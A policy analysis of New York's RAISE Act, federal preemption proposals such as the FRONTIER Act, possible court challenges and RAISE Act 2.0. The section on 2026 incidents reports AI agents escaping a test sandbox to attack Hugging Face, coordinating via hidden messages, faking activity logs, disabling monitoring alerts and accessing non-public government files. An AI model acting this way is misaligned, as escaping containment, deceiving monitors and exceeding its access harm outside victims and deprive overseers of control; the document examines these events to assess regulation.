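The best argument for a federal law is that the danger is national. A model could help someone release a nerve agent in Chicago whether or not its developer had filed its paperwork in Albany. New York can at most keep a model out of the state, while Washington could stop its release everywhere. The federal government also has weapons scientists and classified intelligence about what terrorist groups are attempting, while DIGIT has compliance staff and the companies' own summaries.

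Another argument for federal preemption is that if companies adopt New York's rules nationwide, as Gounardes hoped, people in Texas will live under rules their representatives never voted on. MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* (2026) reports that Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, repeated the industry's complaint about conflicting state rules, warning against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

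On 2 June 2026, OpenAI proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress would adopt the substance of the California, New York and Illinois laws, then preempt state laws on the same risks. This answers the complaint that preemption is just deregulation. OpenAI also proposed requirements that New York's law lacks, including yearly outside audits and mandatory testing by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation before a model's release. But the center could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the center missed its deadline.

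In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, examined the proposal clause by clause. She found that Congress could preempt state laws in a day, but that the tests, the definitions and the pool of qualified auditors would take years to develop. For a while, neither the states nor Washington might have working rules. She also warned that unless Congress defined "the same frontier safety risks" precisely, the courts would have to decide which state laws survived.

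Congress could deal with Khan's timing problem by delaying preemption until the federal rules are working. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), raised an objection that is harder to answer, saying that preemption turns the states' minimum into "a federal ceiling". If researchers found a new danger in 2028, neither California nor New York could respond to it, and Congress might take years.

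The case for a federal law is therefore stronger than the case for barring states from going further. Supporters of preemption are right that without a federal ceiling, the strictest large state ends up setting the national rule. But the choice depends largely on whether one trusts Congress to keep its law up to date, and its record on technology gives little reason for that trust.

### The Great American AI Act

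Two days after OpenAI's proposal, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but let them regulate how people use AI.

The draft's safety rules resembled New York's. Developers with revenue above $500 million would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million a day. But companies would have had 15 days to report most serious incidents, so New York would have lost the 72-hour deadline that Gounardes and Bores had negotiated.

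Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of New York, California and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules instead. The draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). New York might have argued that part of its law survived. Trahan told an interviewer that states could still regulate what happens when a company releases a model or afterward (Hendrix 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*), and New York's transparency reports are due on the day of release.

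If Congress had passed the draft in late 2026, as Trahan assumed, the RAISE Act would have lost its main provisions just before taking effect. New York could have enforced them once preemption expired in December 2029, unless Congress renewed it. Trahan wanted an expiry date so that Congress would have to review its work. She pointed to Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as a policy Congress had never been forced to reconsider.

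She also set a condition, saying, "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard." By her test, preemption without such a standard is a moratorium, and that term fairly describes the 2025 proposal.

The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group for large technology companies, praised the draft, according to CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* (2026). Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, opposed its preemption clause. The leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Because Trahan's own party opposed the draft, it had little chance of passing in that form.

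### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split the package into separate bills. The safety bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), came out on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Much of its wording matches New York's law, including the rules on registering owners of 5 percent or more and naming three contacts. But the bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is stricter in several respects.

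| | New York (final law) | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Stolen weights or loss of control | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured | Always reportable |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours |
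| Outside audit | None | Every year, plus assessments at least every six months for the very largest developers |
| Ban on false statements | Covers any statement about catastrophic risk | Covers only reports on new models, and only knowing falsehoods |
| Power to stop a dangerous model | None | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation of the reporting and audit rules, and $10 million for violating an order to suspend or restrict a model, with each day a new violation |

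The bill would therefore have restored some of what Gounardes lost in the December 2025 negotiations. A company would have had to report the theft of a model's weights even if no one had been hurt. The government could also have stopped a dangerous model, but only a federal official could have ordered it, and each final order would have lapsed after 90 days unless the official renewed it.

In return, the bill would have barred states from adopting or enforcing rules that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. Those areas cover New York's safety frameworks, transparency reports, quarterly summaries and 72-hour rule. They probably cover registration too, which would have left DIGIT with almost nothing to administer under the RAISE Act.

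A court would probably have rejected any argument by New York that a law already on the books when Congress acted imposed no "new" obligations. The bill also barred states from enforcing the laws it covered, which would make little sense if it spared existing ones.

New York's attorney general could have chosen to receive incident reports and sue under the federal law, which would have allowed larger fines than New York's. But she could not have sued over a violation once the US attorney general had done so, and if he sued after her, her case would have had to wait for his. A federal administration friendly to a company could have filed a suit, pursued it slowly and kept New York's on hold. Gounardes's social media laws would have been safer, because the bill left states free to protect minors from AI and to pass general laws that don't single out AI developers.

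The bill repeated the mistake Khan had warned about by preempting state law immediately while delaying the federal duties. If Congress enacted it unchanged on 1 March 2027, New York would have to stop enforcing most of its law that day. The Commerce Department would have until 28 August to set up a system for incident reports, and companies would have until March 2028 to publish the required frameworks and undergo their first audit. If thieves stole a model's weights in April, the developer would have no federal system for reporting the theft, and the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois could no longer require a report.

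Companies would probably leave their existing frameworks online during that year, partly because European rules still apply to them, but nobody in the United States could fine them under a frontier safety law for ignoring their promises. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raised the same problem and also objected that preemption no longer had an expiry date and that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

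By September, eleven other bills from the package had cleared the House Science Committee, but the FRONTIER Act was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Did Republicans have no plan?

Gounardes's claim that Republicans had no plan for a national standard was close to the truth when he made it in December 2025. The ten-year ban contained no safety rules. Trump's order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and asked his advisers to draft legislation, but it proposed no safety requirements for frontier models. In March 2026 the White House again urged Congress to preempt state laws. Its June order asked companies to submit their strongest models for voluntary government cybersecurity tests of up to 30 days.

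His claim became outdated in June 2026, when Obernolte endorsed binding safety rules, two other Republicans backed the draft, and the revised bill went further than New York's law on several points. Still, only a few members of Congress held that position, and no Republican leader had brought a frontier safety bill to a vote in either house. In October 2026, Gounardes responded to the uncertainty by proposing stricter state rules, which the FRONTIER Act could have made unenforceable if it had passed.

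### Could a court strike the law down?

The constitutional argument about commerce rests on the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine courts infer from Congress's power to regulate trade among the states. Under this doctrine, a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, or burden interstate trade far more than a law's local benefits justify, even when Congress has not legislated.

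The RAISE Act applies equally to developers from San Francisco and Manhattan. In 2023, the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it affects conduct elsewhere. AI companies would also struggle to show that the RAISE Act is a heavy burden, since California already requires most of the same documents.

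A challenger might do better by attacking the exemptions, because New York exempts Empire AI and research at its own universities but not research at a university in Massachusetts. Even then, a court would ask whether the exempt institutions compete with companies such as OpenAI, and a judge could strike out the exemptions and keep the rest of the law.

The free speech argument is more serious. The First Amendment limits a government's power to force people and companies to speak, and the RAISE Act mostly requires companies to publish information. Since 1985 the Supreme Court has allowed states to require businesses to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what they sell, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. The federal appeals court that covers New York has applied this rule broadly. In 2009 it upheld New York City's requirement that chain restaurants post calorie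 counts.

A company's assessment of whether its model could help build a weapon is partly an opinion, unlike a calorie count. In 2024, the federal appeals court for California and other western states found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. An AI company could argue that New York likewise forces it to discuss a disputed subject in public. New York could answer that California was pressuring companies over their users' lawful speech, while the RAISE Act concerns the safety of a product, as drug labels do.

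New York probably has the stronger argument, but the outcome is uncertain for the safety frameworks and the public summaries of risk assessments. Incident reports are safer because they are mostly factual and go confidentially to a regulator. The law also lets each company set its own danger thresholds, which weakens it as regulation but helps it in court because the state isn't dictating the company's opinion. The June 2025 bill's ban on risky releases would have raised different questions, since it restricted what a company could do with its product.

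No one appears to have sued over the RAISE Act so far. The Justice Department has joined disputes over other kinds of AI law, including a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning biased decisions by AI systems in areas such as hiring and health care. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado over that law in April 2026, raising both the commerce and the compelled speech arguments, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026).

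Two weeks later the department joined the case with a different argument, that Colorado was forcing companies to discriminate by race and sex. New York's law does not address bias, so that argument would not work against it. But the department also complained of "onerous policy, assessment, and disclosure requirements" (Prentzel, 2026, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*), and a frontier safety law consists of such requirements. Colorado had repealed its law by July (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*), although a federal proposal that month still singled it out.

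In August the Justice Department backed xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of real people (Constantin 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Given that support, and because OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed New York's final law, xAI is the company most likely to sue New York.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

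Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Politico reported that her new version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

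Such a law would set a minimum standard, and New York could keep any stricter rules. Each law is stricter in places, so comparing them would take work. New York's rule on false statements covers more than the July bill's, and New York also requires more detailed frameworks, so it might keep those parts. The federal definition of a reportable incident would probably replace New York's narrower one.

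A federal floor would be hard to enact while Trump is president. Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House, 31 more than Democrats have, and 67 in the Senate, 11 more than they have. A bill that overrides stricter state laws would suit Trump better, but it would have to pass the House, where most of Trahan's party opposed her milder draft.

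The outgoing Congress could still act in December. Members are negotiating over what to attach to the annual defense bill, though the public dispute over that bill is about exports of AI chips to China. The FRONTIER Act's two main authors are now divided over preemption, so a deal before January looks unlikely. In late November, Crowell & Moring was still telling clients to expect the RAISE Act to take effect on 1 January.

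## Would the law have caught the AI incidents of 2026?

During 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) got into several outside organizations' systems without permission. If New York's final law had been in force, it would probably not have required a report on the July attack on Hugging Face, the opening of Australian government files in June, or the three breaches that Anthropic disclosed. The Hugging Face attack comes closest to requiring a report, because it might meet the law's clause on models that deceive their developers.

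### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model could hack. The company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking other computers, and confined the two models to an isolated environment. They got out and, from 11 to 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. They were apparently trying to find the answers to the test.

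About 1,200 agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face shut the intrusion down itself, days before OpenAI linked the breach to its own tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company identified its agents' likely role on 20 July and told the public the next day.

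Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, compared the attack with the identical incident definitions in New York, California and Illinois law and concluded that arguably none of the three laws required a report. Three of the four reportable types depend on harm that did not happen. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but that counts only if someone dies or is injured. The agents also carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which fits the definition of catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold.

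That leaves the fourth type, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Stronger evidence came in August, when METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI allowed to investigate, found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports. Developers use such logs to monitor their agents, so faking them fits the law's wording well.

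### Does it matter that this was a test?

California's law excludes safety evaluations only from its fourth type of incident, and only when the developer designed the evaluation "to elicit this behavior", meaning deception that gets around the developer's controls. This is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

If researchers set a trap to see whether a model will falsify its logs, and it does, they don't have to report it to the state. This exclusion probably does not cover OpenAI's test, which was designed to measure hacking ability, not to see whether the agents would escape and deceive their monitors. The company could argue that a hacking test with the filters off invites a model to attack any barrier it meets, including the one around the test. But reading the exclusion that broadly would let companies keep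 many accidents from the state, since developers constantly test their models.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. The deception must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and Arnold and Llerena doubted that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries did so. They pointed out that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the harm it could do. But the attack combined two of the events in the definition of catastrophic risk, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, and the victim was a real company. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. After saying this publicly, OpenAI would struggle to argue that the attack revealed no new danger.

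At a California legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports in that state, said the attack "did not meet the threshold". His view doesn't bind New York, and he gave it before METR published its findings about the logs. But lawyers advising a company in New York would cite it, and a court might hesitate to fine a company that had followed another state's reading of the same words.

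New York's law would also have had to cover the models. It clearly covers GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released, but it covers the unreleased model only if someone developed or operated it at least partly in New York. Hugging Face's New York City headquarters might help the state's case, but an attack on a New York company does not necessarily mean that the model operated in the state.

A later event may fit the fourth type better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exclusion for tests would not apply. The state would still have to show that the agents had used deception and that the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

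### When the clocks would have run out

If the attack was reportable and the reporting periods began on 20 July, OpenAI's report was due by 23 July in New York and by 4 August in California. The company published its first account on 21 July, so the shorter deadline that Gounardes and Bores had won would have made no difference.

The reporting clocks may have started earlier. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* describes a months-long breakout before the attack. If what OpenAI knew in May supported a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred, its report would have been due by 3 June in New York and by 15 June in California. Either report would have reached officials weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The most important question is therefore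 which early signs a company must report, and the final law requires very few.

The 72-hour deadline and the "reasonable belief" standard make required reports due sooner but do not add to the list of reportable events. On the New York State Senate website, Gounardes claimed both among the RAISE Act's advantages over California's law.

The June 2025 bill would have been much more likely to cover this attack because its wider definition of a safety incident, summarized in Willkie (2025), did not require deception or an injury and made no exception for tests. OpenAI could still have argued about whether the risk had increased, but that would have been its only argument instead of one of three.

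### What a report would have contained

Even if OpenAI had filed a report, New York would have learned less from it than from the company's own announcement. The law doesn't require any of the details that Arnold and Llerena say officials would want to know, such as how difficult it was to escape the test environment, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before, and how quickly it warned those affected.

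The outside investigation had gaps too. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. New York's attorney general could try to obtain the missing information by subpoena.

Her stronger case might rest on OpenAI's own statements rather than on an incident report. If OpenAI had promised monitoring in its safety framework and not carried it out, she could have sought a fine. She could also have examined the company's public statements. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI assured people that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs of escape, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. New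 York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could cover such assurances, unless OpenAI made them reasonably and in good faith.

### The Australian files

In June, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that Bonta's complaint against the company includes the June incident.

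This is a weaker candidate for a report than the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody appears to have been injured, and opening files, even sensitive ones, is far from causing $1 billion in damage. The fourth type would require evidence that the agent had deceived OpenAI, and an agent's actions can go unnoticed by its developer without the agent deceiving anyone.

The length of the deadline would have mattered more here if the event had been reportable. Even if OpenAI learned of the access as late as 31 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have ended by 3 September, a week before the company told Australia. Under California's 15-day rule, a report on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of the access on or after 26 August.

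But the report would have gone to an office in New York, and the law doesn't require a developer to tell the victim. DIGIT may pass reports to "other governmental entities", but the statute doesn't specify whether that includes foreign governments. If DIGIT read the phrase narrowly, New York could have held a report about Australian files without telling Australia.

### Anthropic's three breaches

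On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations. The breaches happened during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These cases fit the law's definitions poorly for a different reason. If Anthropic's staff set up the tests incorrectly, a model may have attacked a real organization while following its instructions. That would involve no deception, so the fourth type would not apply even if the model had caused considerable trouble. Whether a dishonest model or a badly prepared test caused the breach would matter little to the three organizations, but under New York's law it could determine whether the state learns of the breach.

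The deadline also depends on when the company learns of an incident. If a developer discovers an April incident in July, it has 72 hours from the discovery to report it. A company that monitors its tests closely will therefore have more to report than one that doesn't, although both must explain in their frameworks how they identify critical safety incidents.

| Incident | What the law would have made public | What only officials would have seen | What it could have prevented |
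|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI's safety framework and, on release, the test summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing about the unreleased model or the attack | An incident report, if OpenAI accepted that the fourth type applied. Possibly a mention in the summary of internal risks due on 30 October | Perhaps the escape, if the framework had promised tighter containment and the threat of a fine had made OpenAI provide it |
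| Australian files, June | The same framework. Nothing about the files | At most, a mention in the summary due on 30 October | Very little, because OpenAI did not know about the access for about two months |
| Anthropic's breaches, from April | Anthropic's framework and its reports on released models. Nothing about the breaches | At most, a mention in the summary due on 30 July, the day Anthropic went public, or in the next one | Perhaps some of them, if the framework had committed Anthropic to checking its test setups |

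The quarterly summaries might not mention such incidents because they cover only assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company could decide that a test is not "use", or that a breach with little damage doesn't belong in such an assessment.

DIGIT could close much of this gap if it used its power to add reporting rules and required a short notice whenever an agent gets into an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is hurt. Developers might sue, arguing that the legislature chose four types of incident and DIGIT can't add a fifth.

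They might also complain about the volume of reports, as Jack Clark of Anthropic did in 2025. California's emergency office defended the narrow definition to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". According to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If that were a year's total, the company would send fewer than two short notices a week, which a small office could read.

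### California's first year

California's experience with SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the best available evidence of how the RAISE Act will work.

SB 53 made developers' existing safety frameworks enforceable, but it lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Competition could explain these changes, and so could SB 53 itself, because making promises enforceable gives companies a reason to promise less.

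In February, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53. It said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required (Fortune, 2026). The framework called for special protections against deception and sabotage in models with high cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI had treated this model as high risk. OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework and that high cyber risk alone did not trigger the protections. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report published with the model.

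A company that makes an unclear promise has a considerable advantage if it can wait until it is accused of breaking the promise to explain what the promise meant. New York requires more detailed frameworks, which should make this defense harder.

Nobody outside the state government can say how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The California Legislature exempted the reports from public records requests, and the state's first yearly summary, with anonymized figures, is not due until 2027. The quarterly summaries of internal risks that large developers send to Cal OES are also exempt. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". New York's first report is due a year after its law takes effect, so its legislators could also lack this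 information throughout 2027.

California has announced no penalty under SB 53. When Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, he relied on older laws. According to IBTimes UK, one claim alleges unfair competition, including misleading statements about safety, and the other alleges that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. He is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, while SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million. If each of the 80 losses of control counted as one violation, a defendant would owe about $200,000, although a court might count differently.

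Under the older laws, Bonta can ask the court to order OpenAI to change its testing and give up profits from unlawful conduct, remedies that SB 53's fines do not provide. New York's attorney general could try a similar suit.

The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major AI lab had encountered. The allegations are unproven, but the figure of 80 became public through a lawsuit, and SB 53 would not have revealed it.

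ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". That was largely right. Midas brought the February complaint, OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered their July disclosures, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May that the company had not disclosed, Mission Local reports. New York is worse placed than California to get whistleblower tips. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and found that only the RAISE Act and the Seoul commitments lacked whistleblower protection.

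Supporters of disclosure laws expect them to produce evidence for better rules later. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for building rules around demonstrated risks, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes the law's purpose as generating evidence while officials check what companies claim. By that standard, the first year was disappointing, because the most useful evidence reached the public by other routes. The ban on false statements may have made companies more candid, but nobody can measure that. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) warned in January that the law provides only "disclosure of intentions". That is a fair description of the frameworks, but less so of the test results that companies publish with new models.

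The incidents did change opinions. In August, about a month after the attack became known, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported. On 18 November, a panel appointed by Newsom recommended independent testing and a power to order the emergency shutdown of dangerous models. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The panel would also require companies to report more kinds of incident and cut the deadline for critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If California's legislature agrees, that deadline will be shorter than the 72 hours in Gounardes's law.

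## What would his second bill, RAISE Act 2.0, add?

After the incidents of summer 2026, Gounardes asked AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down. At the end of October, he and Assemblymember Jordan Wright, a Democrat from Harlem, introduced RAISE Act 2.0, which would give New York the power to slow them. The bill would require outside examinations and reports on how far companies have automated their own research, and it would let DIGIT limit the computing power they use.

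### The September appeal

On 3 September, five legislators behind the frontier safety laws of New York, California and Illinois published a joint appeal, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026). It called on every frontier developer to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the terms together, and third parties could verify that each company kept to them. The legislators wanted the companies to cooperate until work on safety and alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend) had clearly overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

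The other signers were Scott Wiener of California and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois. According to a release from Wiener's office, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the appeal followed new reports on the Hugging Face attack and came as OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity. The release lists Bores, Didech and Wiener as the proposers and Gounardes as an additional signer, so the wording may not be his.

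Still, the September statement he signed went well beyond his earlier position. In May 2025, Bores and Gounardes had promised their bill would avoid "hyper-specific rules for research" and hold companies to their own commitments. The statement described coordinated pacing as probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. If that is right, the RAISE Act can't prevent one, because neither a safety plan nor an incident report makes a company slow down. The legislators said they did not see a pact as a substitute for government action, and that AI was advancing faster than governments could act.

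The appeal also fits awkwardly with Gounardes's original reason for wanting a law, which was that competing companies could not trust one another to be careful. A voluntary pact would depend on that same trust, so verification would matter more than the promise. Inspectors might count the chips in a company's data centers and compare its electricity use with its reported training runs, but they could miss chips rented elsewhere. The statement did not propose a speed, name a verifier or suggest a penalty for cheating. Companies would also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors to hold back products. A court might accept safety as a justification, but cautious lawyers would want government approval first.

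Nine days later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the legislators influenced them. Later that month, executives of the largest companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that focused on internal and external audits, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

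### Two smaller bills in May

Gounardes began trying to strengthen the law before the summer's incidents. On 15 May 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendment that settled its text, he introduced two bills.

According to Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, S10373 would make large developers hire independent experts every year to check their compliance, with public summaries of the findings. The bill would restore a requirement that Gounardes and Bores dropped in June 2025.

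The other bill, S10456, would have DIGIT set minimum standards for companies' safety frameworks to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk," according to the New York State Senate's summary. The word "unreasonable" had caused much of the trouble in 2025, but under S10456 a company could read the standards before it released a model. DIGIT would still have to decide what was unreasonable, though it could consult experts and revise its decision.

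The bills would work best together, because auditors would then check frameworks that had to meet the state's minimum. Each went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee on the day he introduced it, as FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) and Legilist's *S 10456* (2026) record. Neither had advanced when he introduced RAISE Act 2.0, Senate Bill S10731, which went further than both.

| Subject | Final law | RAISE Act 2.0 |
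|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Also frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on their models over three years |
| Reports on automated AI research and computing | None | Every quarter |
| Risk assessments | On a schedule the company sets in its framework | Every 90 days |
| Events reportable within 72 hours | Four types of critical safety incident | Also significant increases in a model's risk or in its ability to automate research |
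| Outside check | None | Independent examiners with a state license |
| State power over development | None based on risk | DIGIT could limit computing, and the attorney general could seek court orders to stop dangerous activity |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day |

### Why spending catches companies that revenue misses

StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) says the spending test is meant to reach well-funded companies that have little revenue because they have not yet released a product.

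Suppose a new laboratory raises $3 billion from investors, sells nothing, and spends $200 million on its models in 2027, $350 million in 2028 and $600 million in 2029. The final law would impose only the lighter duties on it throughout, but RAISE Act 2.0 would impose the full duties once its three-year spending passed $1 billion, toward the end of 2029.

The example also shows that a laboratory could build several frontier models before it qualified, since $1 billion would pay for seven training runs of 10^26 operations at the rental price used earlier. A company would reach the threshold much sooner if salaries, failed experiments and chip purchases all counted than if only final training runs did, as under the June 2025 bill.

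The laboratory would escape the FRONTIER Act's similar test, which also requires some revenue, but not Gounardes's.

### Why automated research is the new concern

AI developers use their own models to write software, run experiments and analyze the results. If those models help build better ones, which then do more of the research on the next generation, progress could speed up with less and less human involvement. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement.

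The bill would require companies to report how much of the work they have automated because, once most of it is automated, a small further increase can greatly speed it up. Suppose a project takes a team 100 days, and an AI system takes over part of the work and does it almost instantly. Raising the automated share from 50 to 55 percent cuts the project from 50 days to 45, which is a small gain. Raising it from 90 to 95 percent cuts the project from ten days to five, which doubles the speed. A company could therefore go from modest gains to very rapid ones without any single change that looked dramatic from the outside.

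Real research will not speed up this much, because people still choose what to work on and experiments take time to run. As AI does more of the staff's work, progress will depend more on how many chips are available for experiments. A state worried about automated research therefore has good reason to ask about computing as well.

Automation also makes supervision harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing." If a model with a hidden flaw writes the training exercises for its successor, the successor may learn the flaw too, and fewer employees will be able to notice it.

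The final law covers the risks of using models internally but does not require disclosure of how much research the models do. RAISE Act 2.0 would require quarterly reports on how much of that research is automated, including whether models are speeding up work on their successors.

Measuring it will be the hard part. A company could report the share of its code that AI writes, which can be high even when people choose every project and check every change. It could instead report the share of projects that AI runs on its own, which would be lower. Unless DIGIT picks one measure and defines it precisely, companies' reports won't be comparable, and each company will have a reason to choose the lower figure.

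### Reports, examiners and signatures

RAISE Act 2.0 would require companies to assess risks every 90 days, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. This would close a gap in the final law, which seems to let a company skip a quarter by not assessing any risks.

The new 72-hour notice would matter more, because a company would have to report a significant increase in a model's risk even if nobody had been hurt. A company that found its agents could break out of a test environment and coordinate an attack, as OpenAI's did in July, would struggle to argue that the risk had not increased. It could still dispute what "significant" means, since every new model is more capable than the last.

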